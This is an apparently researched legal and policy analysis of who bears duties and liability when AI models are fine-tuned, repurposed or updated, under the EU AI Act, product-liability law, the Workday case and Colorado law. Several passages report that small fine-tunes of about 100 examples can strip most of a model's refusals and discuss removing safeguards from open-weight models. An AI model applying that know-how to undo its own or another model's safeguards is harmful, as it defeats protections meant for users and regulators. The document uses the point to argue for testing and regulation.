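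A company that modifies a model only for its own use may avoid these duties. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and if the model does not have systemic risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that these conditions are vague. A company might modify a model for its back office and later come to depend on it to serve customers, which would end the exemption.

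### Whether compute is the right measure

The main objection to the threshold is that a very small fine-tune can greatly change a model's safety. Guo and colleagues removed most of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples. At 200 tokens per example and five passes, that took about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one 50-millionth of the threshold in the discharge example. Han and Takahashi's adapter changed how models respond to harmful requests with no retraining.

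Another weakness is that if several companies modify a model in turn, the last version could differ greatly from the first without any one company having crossed the threshold.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the European Commission could in principle decide that a modification using less compute had changed a model significantly. However, in its published answers to common questions, the Commission describes the test purely in terms of compute and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Loss of refusals in a small model might not meet the legal test anyway, because it need not make the model more capable and systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models.

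The European Commission has practical reasons for setting a high compute threshold. If every fine-tune created a new provider, the makers of more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face could each have had to write documentation. Many small organisations have to work out whether they are providers, and they can usually estimate compute, which is a single number. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says it may consider benchmarks in future.

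The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models alike. Fine-tuning an 80-billion-parameter model on a given dataset takes ten times as much compute as fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one, so under a fixed threshold, a company that chose the larger model would reach it with a tenth of the data. The relative threshold instead depends on how much data the original developer trained the model on. If the discharge company's base model had been trained on only 3 trillion tokens, the company would reach the threshold after fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

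For most models, lowering the threshold at which a modifier counts as a provider would do little for safety. The extra duties concern documentation and copyright, and none requires the modifier to check that the model still refuses harmful requests. A hospital that uses an adapted model would gain more from tests of that model, and it needs those tests anyway.

The objection is much stronger for a model with systemic risk whose weights are public, because someone could remove its safeguards with little compute and have no duties as a model provider. The Commission reasons that only large modifications are beyond the original developer's foresight, which implies that the developer should consider small ones in its risk assessment. Protection then depends on whether the developer tested how the model behaves after a small fine-tune. A measure of changed behaviour, such as Pacchiardi and colleagues'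 capability profiles, would be closer to the legal criterion, but it would need a threshold that nobody has yet justified.

### When a new purpose creates a high-risk system

A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. The strictest rules apply if the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess under EU product-safety law.

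Annex III lists filtering and ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk is the provider of the resulting system. This rule also covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. CERRE gives an example almost identical to the ranking tool. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a recruitment purpose, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

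The ranking company might be a provider even without Article 25(1)(c). If the API supplies only a model, the company has built a new system and is its provider under the ordinary definition. If the API supplies a complete general-purpose system, with its own filters and other components, the company has repurposed that system and is its provider under Article 25(1)(c). The company's duties are the same either way, but the supplier's duty to help it falls under Article 25(4) if the supplier provided only a model and under Article 25(2) if it provided a system.

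It is less certain whether the discharge tool is high-risk. Drafting letters is not obviously a purpose listed in Annex III, so the answer probably depends on whether the tool is a medical device that an outside body must assess. A tool that only summarises what doctors have recorded may not be such a device, but it would be much more likely to qualify if the company added a feature that recommended changes to a patient's medicines.

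Article 25 also covers organisations that rebrand a high-risk system or make a substantial modification to one. The table applies when the upstream developer offers its model in the EU.

| What happens | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The discharge company fine-tunes on 100 million tokens and sells the tool | Upstream developer | Discharge company |
| The ranking company writes a prompt and sells the tool | Upstream developer | Ranking company |
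| A recruitment agency resells the ranking tool under its own name | Upstream developer | Agency, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| An employer builds its own ranking tool for its own use | Upstream developer | Employer, which is also the deployer |
| A laboratory trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion more tokens and publishes it | Laboratory, for the modified model | Nobody, until someone builds a system |

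A provider cannot always avoid high-risk status by calling its system general-purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them. The law firm William Fry concludes that providers of general-purpose assistants cannot rely on contractual exclusions that are not backed up in practice.

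Many suppliers restrict high-risk uses without excluding them. OpenAI, for example, requires a person to review high-stakes decisions. An assistant sold on such terms might count as high-risk under the draft.

This would affect the supplier's customers too, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that is not already high-risk. If an assistant is high-risk from the start, its supplier has the provider's duties, and an employer that uses it to rank applicants may be only a deployer. If the supplier has properly excluded recruitment, the same employer could become the provider of a high-risk system. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to exclude such uses, especially because a clear exclusion also frees them from the Article 25(2) duty to help the new provider. An employer should check whether an assistant's terms exclude recruitment before its recruiters use the assistant on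 CVs.

### Staff who use a general assistant

Purpose is harder to establish when nobody sets out to build a recruitment tool. In one of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

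Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed purpose is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Commission's draft gives examples such as classifying documents and reorganising information, provided the system does not assess the specific case. The exemption does not apply to profiling, which broadly means using software to evaluate people from their personal data.

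A summary that keeps the order and content of a CV looks like preparation for an assessment. A table that scores five applicants on their experience looks much more like an assessment itself, and probably like profiling. But the size of the harm to an applicant does not depend on whether the recruiter asked for a summary or a score. If the assistant's summary leaves out a licence that the CV lists, the recruiter may reject a qualified applicant.

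CERRE raises the same problem about a university where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand. The teachers make every decision about a student, but a wrong model answer could lower many grades. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

That worry is reasonable, because a company with 20 recruiters could hardly do a provider's work for a chatbot it did not build. But under a high threshold, an employer could use informal prompts to get much the same result as the ranking tool without any of the duties. A workable test would be whether the output compares or scores people. The employer could apply this test before any dispute, for example by letting recruiters request summaries but not comparisons.

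### Agents that move into high-risk tasks

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools. It can do the work of a recruitment tool even when nobody chose to use it as one. Suppose an employer connects a general office agent to its email, calendar and files, and a manager asks it to fill Thursday's interview slots. The agent opens the folder of applications, compares the candidates and invites five of them.

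CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) a poor fit for such cases because it is written for cases where someone has changed the system's purpose. Here, the manager asked for appointments and the supplier sold a general assistant. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to show when the agent is high-risk, but not whether the supplier or the employer is the provider.

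Under the draft's rule on foreseeable uses, the supplier would probably be the provider if it sold the agent for general office work and did not exclude recruitment. If it did exclude recruitment, the employer looks more responsible, since it gave the agent access to the applications. The employer can reduce the legal and practical risk by denying the agent access to the folder of applications, and could tell from its logs whether the agent had begun to choose between candidates elsewhere.

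The original supplier may not know that a customer has repurposed its system. CERRE finds no clear duty in the Act for the customer to tell the original provider, and a supplier with many API customers cannot monitor everything they build. Once a customer has repurposed a system, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system. CERRE also finds it unclear whether a supplier that has excluded high-risk changes might still have to help under Article 25(4) when someone uses its system as a component.

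### The duties and when they begin

The provider has most of the duties, but the deployer controls how people use the system. The table shows how the main duties apply to the ranking tool.

| Matter | Ranking company, as provider | Employer, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life | Monitor the tool, warn the provider of risks and suspend use if necessary |
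| Data | Check the data used to develop and test the tool, including for bias | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand, question and override it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
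| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| People affected | Explain the tool's limits to the employer | Tell applicants that it uses the tool |
| Before use | Assess compliance, sign a declaration and register the tool in an EU database | In some cases, assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Serious incidents | Investigate and report them to the authorities | Inform the provider and the authorities |

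For employment tools, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to check the ranking company's work before it sells the product. This makes the quality of the company's own tests especially important.

The fundamental rights assessment applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. A public hospital that used the ranking tool to hire nurses would have to do one, but an ordinary retailer probably would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority.

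None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and a year later for those covered by product-safety law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason. The duty to report serious incidents begins on the same dates, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

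The ranking company therefore has about a year to prepare, and the discharge company has about 20 months if its tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, already apply to both.

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the ranking company uses one of these older models, it might not receive the required documentation from the model's provider until four months before its own duties begin. The company would be wise to ask for the documentation sooner or choose a newer model.

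The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to those already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the final regulation, give this date as 2 August 2026. They also give a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, whether or not their design changes. A job applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether the employer's tool is exempt.

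### Who supervises the finished system

The Commission, through its AI Office, is the only authority that enforces the duties of model providers. Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. These powers let it demand documents, test the system and order corrections.

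If the upstream developer sold its own recruitment product, the AI Office could investigate the model and the product together. The ranking tool comes from a different company, so a national authority would normally supervise it. That authority might trace an unfair score to the model but could not order the upstream developer to change the model. Under the 2024 text, a national authority that cannot obtain information about a model may ask the AI Office to get it.

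The 2026 amendments added Articles 75c and 75d, which require the Commission to set out procedures for enforcement against AI systems, and it has published a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the proposed rules on access to case files and time limits for enforcement, but recommends stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. This could matter to a small downstream company that has evidence against a supplier it depends on.

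The Commission has also promised guidelines on Article 25, with more detailed examples of when a deployer or another company becomes a provider, but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in May, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Neither set will bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until the Article 25 guidelines appear, an employer whose recruiters use a general assistant on CVs has to judge for itself whether it is a provider, and should record its reasons.

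## Whether law should bind the original developer, the adapter or both

Under the EU AI Act, most companies that fine-tune a model have no duties as model providers, while whoever builds a high-risk system has nearly all the duties for it. Legislators could divide responsibility differently. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating downstream developers directly, requiring upstream developers to limit the risks of modification, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance. Most of their examples concern severe misuse, such as a model that gives advice on chemical weapons after someone has overridden its refusals. The question of who should act may have a different answer for errors such as a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

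| | Upstream developer | Downstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the use | Seldom | Usually |
| Can change the model | Fully, before release | Through fine-tuning, if it has the weights or a suitable API |
| Can pay for precautions and for harm | Usually | Ranges from multinationals to single individuals |
| How many there are | Few | Many thousands |
| Once the weights are public | Cannot monitor or recall copies | Controls its own copy |

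### Regulating downstream developers directly

If the law binds only upstream developers, an adapter can undo a legally required safeguard without breaking any rule. Regulating adapters directly would let an authority act against the company that made the change. Adapters' duties could range from registering and updating the model's documentation to producing a safety case for the modified model. Even a simple register would let regulators identify the adapters.

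Medicine and aviation both regulate modification in this way. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug matches the original in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. European regulators sort changes to an approved drug by risk, so a company can make minor changes after notifying the authority but needs approval for major ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that an adapter could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. However, a generic manufacturer tries to copy a product, whereas the discharge company fine-tunes its model to change it.

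Aircraft modification is a closer match. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. A fine-tuned model should also be assessed as a whole. But the aircraft already has a certificate to compare against, and engineers can usually tell a minor change from a major one beforehand. The size of a fine-tune is a poor guide to whether the change is minor or major, since 100 ordinary training examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

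The main objection to binding adapters is their number. At one working day each, reviewing the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would take one person almost 700 years. Keeping up with new ones would take another 300 to 350 reviewers. Small companies would find the compliance costs hardest to bear, and some would ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. The usual reply is that the law should cover only a few adapters, so its effect would depend on the criteria for selecting them.

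Adapters may also be unable to find or fix problems in a model they did not train. That is a good reason not to make them explain the model's behaviour, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing. The discharge company, for example, can compare its adapted model with the original without seeing the original's training data.

### Requiring upstream developers to limit the risks

Upstream developers are few and mostly well funded, and many already do some of what a law might require. Such a law could make them test how fine-tuning affects their safeguards, vet customers, or run extra checks on any fine-tune that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. They could also leave a margin in their own safety cases for changes customers are likely to make.

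Chemical and food suppliers have comparable duties. In the EU, a company that sells certain ingredients for explosives has to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. US manufacturers of food additives have to give food producers directions for staying within safe limits. Equivalent directions for a base model might list the languages, document lengths and kinds of fine-tuning that the developer has tested.

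Most of these duties stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. A buyer of chemicals uses up the supply and has to come back for more, but anyone can keep copying a downloaded model.

Strict duties on the original developer could also cause harm even where they work. A developer that is responsible for every modification may forbid modification, and then the discharge tool would not exist. Monitoring could require the developer to store customers' data for long periods, which would be a serious problem if the data included patients' records. Williams and colleagues add that a developer might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself, although the law could prevent this by binding whoever has economic control.

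The best way to regulate a developer that publishes its model's weights is to apply the duty before release. The developer can fine-tune its own model cheaply and measure which safeguards still work. It should also assess whether the model would be dangerous without any safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them. The case for regulating the original developer is therefore convincing for risks such as weapons design. It is much weaker for risks in a hospital that uses the model, because no test by the original developer can anticipate how the notes on a particular ward will lead the model to make errors.

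### Relying on liability and guidance

Liability law can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, and it costs a company little unless its product hurts someone. One reason to apply it to adapters is that the discharge company can foresee a medication error more easily than the base model's developer can, so a court could fairly expect the discharge company to take precautions. Guidance is quicker to issue than legislation, and courts may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

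But liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to prove what went wrong inside a product they cannot inspect. A small adapter may have no money to pay compensation. An upstream developer can also use contracts to make its customers cover any claims against it. Williams and colleagues doubt that existing liability law gives developers enough reason to reduce risk, but they suggest legislators could strengthen it, for instance by presuming a developer responsible unless it proves otherwise.

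### A combined proposal

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and require upstream developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Governments would regulate adapters only if modified models later caused enough harm. In 2025, verified cases of such harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm.

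If regulation became necessary, an adapter would have duties only if the law already covered the original model and the adapter either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think its modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be an explicit warning from the upstream developer or a large gain in dangerous skills. The adapter would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

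This would catch someone who removes safeguards on purpose. It would probably miss the discharge company, which might weaken its model's refusals by accident and, without testing, never know. A rule that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to test. Upstream developers could warn every customer that fine-tuning may weaken refusals, but if that warning were enough to trigger the duties, they would apply to nearly every adapter. A better minimum would be a short before-and-after test for anyone who sells a fine-tuned model, because it costs little and companies would no longer benefit from not knowing.

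### Product liability in the EU

The EU has already strengthened liability law in some of the ways Williams and colleagues discuss. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, regardless of fault. The law firm Covington (2025) lists the inclusion of AI and other software among the main changes. A patient injured because of the discharge tool would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

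The directive can hold both the adapter and the upstream developer liable. Article 8 covers the manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a defective component that caused the product's defect. A base model inside a commercial tool would probably count as a component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is also liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

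Suppose the tool adds a blood thinner to a letter, the doctor misses it and the patient bleeds. The discharge company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor, although it could argue that a draft meant for checking was not defective. The upstream developer can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the design of the finished tool and not in the developer's model. If the company had run the base and adapted models on the same patients, the results would help show which model introduced the error.

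The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. If the upstream developer gave the weights away, the patient might therefore have a claim only against the discharge company. It is debatable whether a large company acts non-commercially when it publishes a model that also attracts customers to its paid services.

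The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain, because courts can order a company to disclose it in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers largely answer the objection that injured people cannot examine how the product works.

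However, the directive does not help people harmed by the ranking tool, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A qualified applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked last would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on discrimination.

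The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected by the EU from 9 December). Many countries will be late in adopting them. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. An injured person generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, so a patient's rights may depend for a time on the country.

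The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act imposes duties and fines and does not set out when a company must compensate someone its system has harmed. The social democrat Brando Benifei also discussed with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the value chain.

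### The case against Workday

A court in the United States is deciding whether a company that supplies screening software is liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers that used its software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

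Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as the plaintiff Mobley alleges, employers had given its software the job of rejecting candidates. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

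Lin also considered what would happen without such liability. Suppose a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers did not know it did this. The employers would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable. She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's own claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, leaving the claim that its tools had an unjustified effect on certain groups.

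The company behind the ranking tool fits this description of an agent well, but it is less clear whether the developer of its base model does. The model produces the scores, so it contributes more to the decision than a spreadsheet does. But no employer delegated hiring to the developer, and the ranking company wrote the model's instructions. The order does not address suppliers further up the chain.

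Workday has since lost further attempts to narrow the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law and held that Workday's liability under that law would be direct, whether or not its customers were liable. In July she refused to let the company appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

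The applicants have had trouble obtaining evidence. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because it had no right to demand that data from the customers. Some of the customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. The ruling also gives companies a reason to run safety tests through their lawyers and keep the results private, although a downstream developer or an employer would need to see them.

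The court's next major decision is whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants.

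Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a court would have to examine the hiring for each job separately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. If it accepts the argument about configuration, each customer's adaptations will help protect the shared supplier from group claims, even if the fault lies in the software that the customers share.

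### State laws on developers and deployers

A claim against the vendor does not release the employer. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that employment lawyers and the federal anti-discrimination agency hold employers responsible for checking the tools they buy. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so they answer for the tool's results whoever built the model.

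Colorado divides duties between the developer of a decision-making tool and its deployer, but has struggled to settle the details. Its 2024 AI law never took effect. The state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, describes how Colorado's new AI law divides duties between developers and deployers. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limits and types of training data. Deployers must notify people before using it for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and say how to request a human review. For the ranking tool, the company that built it would be the developer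 and the employer would be the deployer.

In a discrimination case under Colorado law, a company that ranks job applicants and the employer that uses its rankings share liability in proportion to their fault. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the ranking company 70% at fault and the employer 30%. If each pays only its own share and the ranking company is bankrupt, the applicant receives $30,000. Under the EU's product liability rules, which cover different harms, an injured person could recover the full amount from any liable company that can pay. Colorado's approach is fairer to a company that did little wrong, but the injured person bears the risk that the other company can't pay.

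The new law itself gives individuals no right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects that this promise is not binding. It asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

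A developer in Colorado is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. This protects developers from liability for uses they could not control, but it also gives them a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. If the ranking company's terms required recruiters to read every application, but its software showed them only the top 30, an employer who used the tool in the normal way could still carry the liability alone. A court or regulator could prevent this by judging the intended use from how the product works as well as from its terms.

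## Keeping assurance valid when the model or its use changes

Test results and safety cases describe one version of a system, used by particular people in a particular way. When any of these changes, some of the evidence stops applying, even though the documents don't look out of date. The upstream developer may replace or withdraw the model. The downstream developer may retrain it or rewrite the prompt. The deployer may change a setting, such as the score at which recruiters stop reading applications. The users may also change, for example when junior doctors join who have never written a discharge letter without the tool.

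Upstream changes can reach the ranking tool through the API at any time. The discharge tool's downloaded model changes only when the company alters it, but the hospital's records may also change. If a new record system lists stopped medicines in a different place, the tool may start to misread them even though its weights have not changed.

### Measured effects of version changes

A newer model can be better on average but worse at particular tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put each of 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models 50 times per model, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

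| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
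| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Almost all of the last fall came from formatting. When the scoring ignored surface details of format, the average dropped by only 0.04 points. Formatting changes still matter to the ranking company, because its software can only use scores in a fixed format. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so an easier task might show fewer changes.

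Repeated tests found 202 reliable declines across all the comparisons, including one directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Asking each question once would have missed most of them, because a single answer from each model went from right to wrong in only 87. Single answers also went from right to wrong in 88 other cases where the repeated tests found no reliable decline.

The closest measured case to the ranking tool is essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes studied shifted the marks by more than chance would explain.

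An employer could tolerate a uniform shift in scores if one version of the model scored every applicant. But if the model changed while a vacancy was open, later applicants would rank lower than equally qualified earlier ones. An employer using a fixed pass mark would have the same problem if the model changed between vacancies.

Updates also affect behaviour that a developer relies on but never asked for. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text. The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3% of judgements worse with one prompt. With a prompt that used a rigid, multi-step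 rubric, updates made judgements worse at much higher rates in nearly every model family. One company's smooth upgrade is therefore weak evidence that the same upgrade will go smoothly for a company with a different prompt.

A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, but the second failed a security test. The difference could have been random, but they also cite Anthropic's account of routing errors in August 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to the model.

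### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" to the system can make that assessment out of date. Article 3(23), reproduced alongside the EU AI Act's *Article 96*, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

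Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone other than the original provider who made the change becomes the system's provider if the system is still high-risk. For the reassessment, CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which says that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance are exempt. This follows from the definition, and Article 43(4) states it explicitly for systems that continue to learn after release. For these systems, the provider must have determined the changes at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

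CERRE applies these rules to the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the initial assessment anticipated all these changes, they are probably substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

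The case is harder when the vendor replaces the tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version and accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor wrote in the initial assessment. Suppose the vendor had planned to adopt later versions of the same model, provided each made no more errors than the original on 2,000 test CVs and met set limits for differences between groups. A new version that passed would be a planned change. If the vendor had not mentioned model changes in the assessment, a significant effect on accuracy would suggest a substantial modification. This could be so even if average accuracy improved, because results could still get worse for some applicants.

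CERRE notes that the scope of the first assessment determines who bears the burden of reassessment later, so vendors have a reason to plan broadly. But a plan that permitted "any future model" without tests would give an applicant no protection, so regulators should check that the plan includes tests, not just that it mentions the change.

A deployer can also alter the risk without changing the code. In another of CERRE's variants, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. CERRE leaves open whether this change is substantial. The vendor could reduce this uncertainty by stating the range of settings it has tested and blocking any settings outside it.

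Small updates can also add up. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy compared with the version before it, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them seeming important. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add work. Comparing each update with the version the provider originally assessed would detect much of this gradual change with little extra work.

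Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date for them. CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as guidance on medical software does.

### A recalibrated risk score

A planned change can meet the legal test and still undermine another company's system. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgical patients. Before the operation, System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients A rates high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for patients A rated high-risk and later for the others, to reduce false alarms for staff. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

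The vendor of System A recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive scores that are distributed differently from those their vendors used to validate them, so System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

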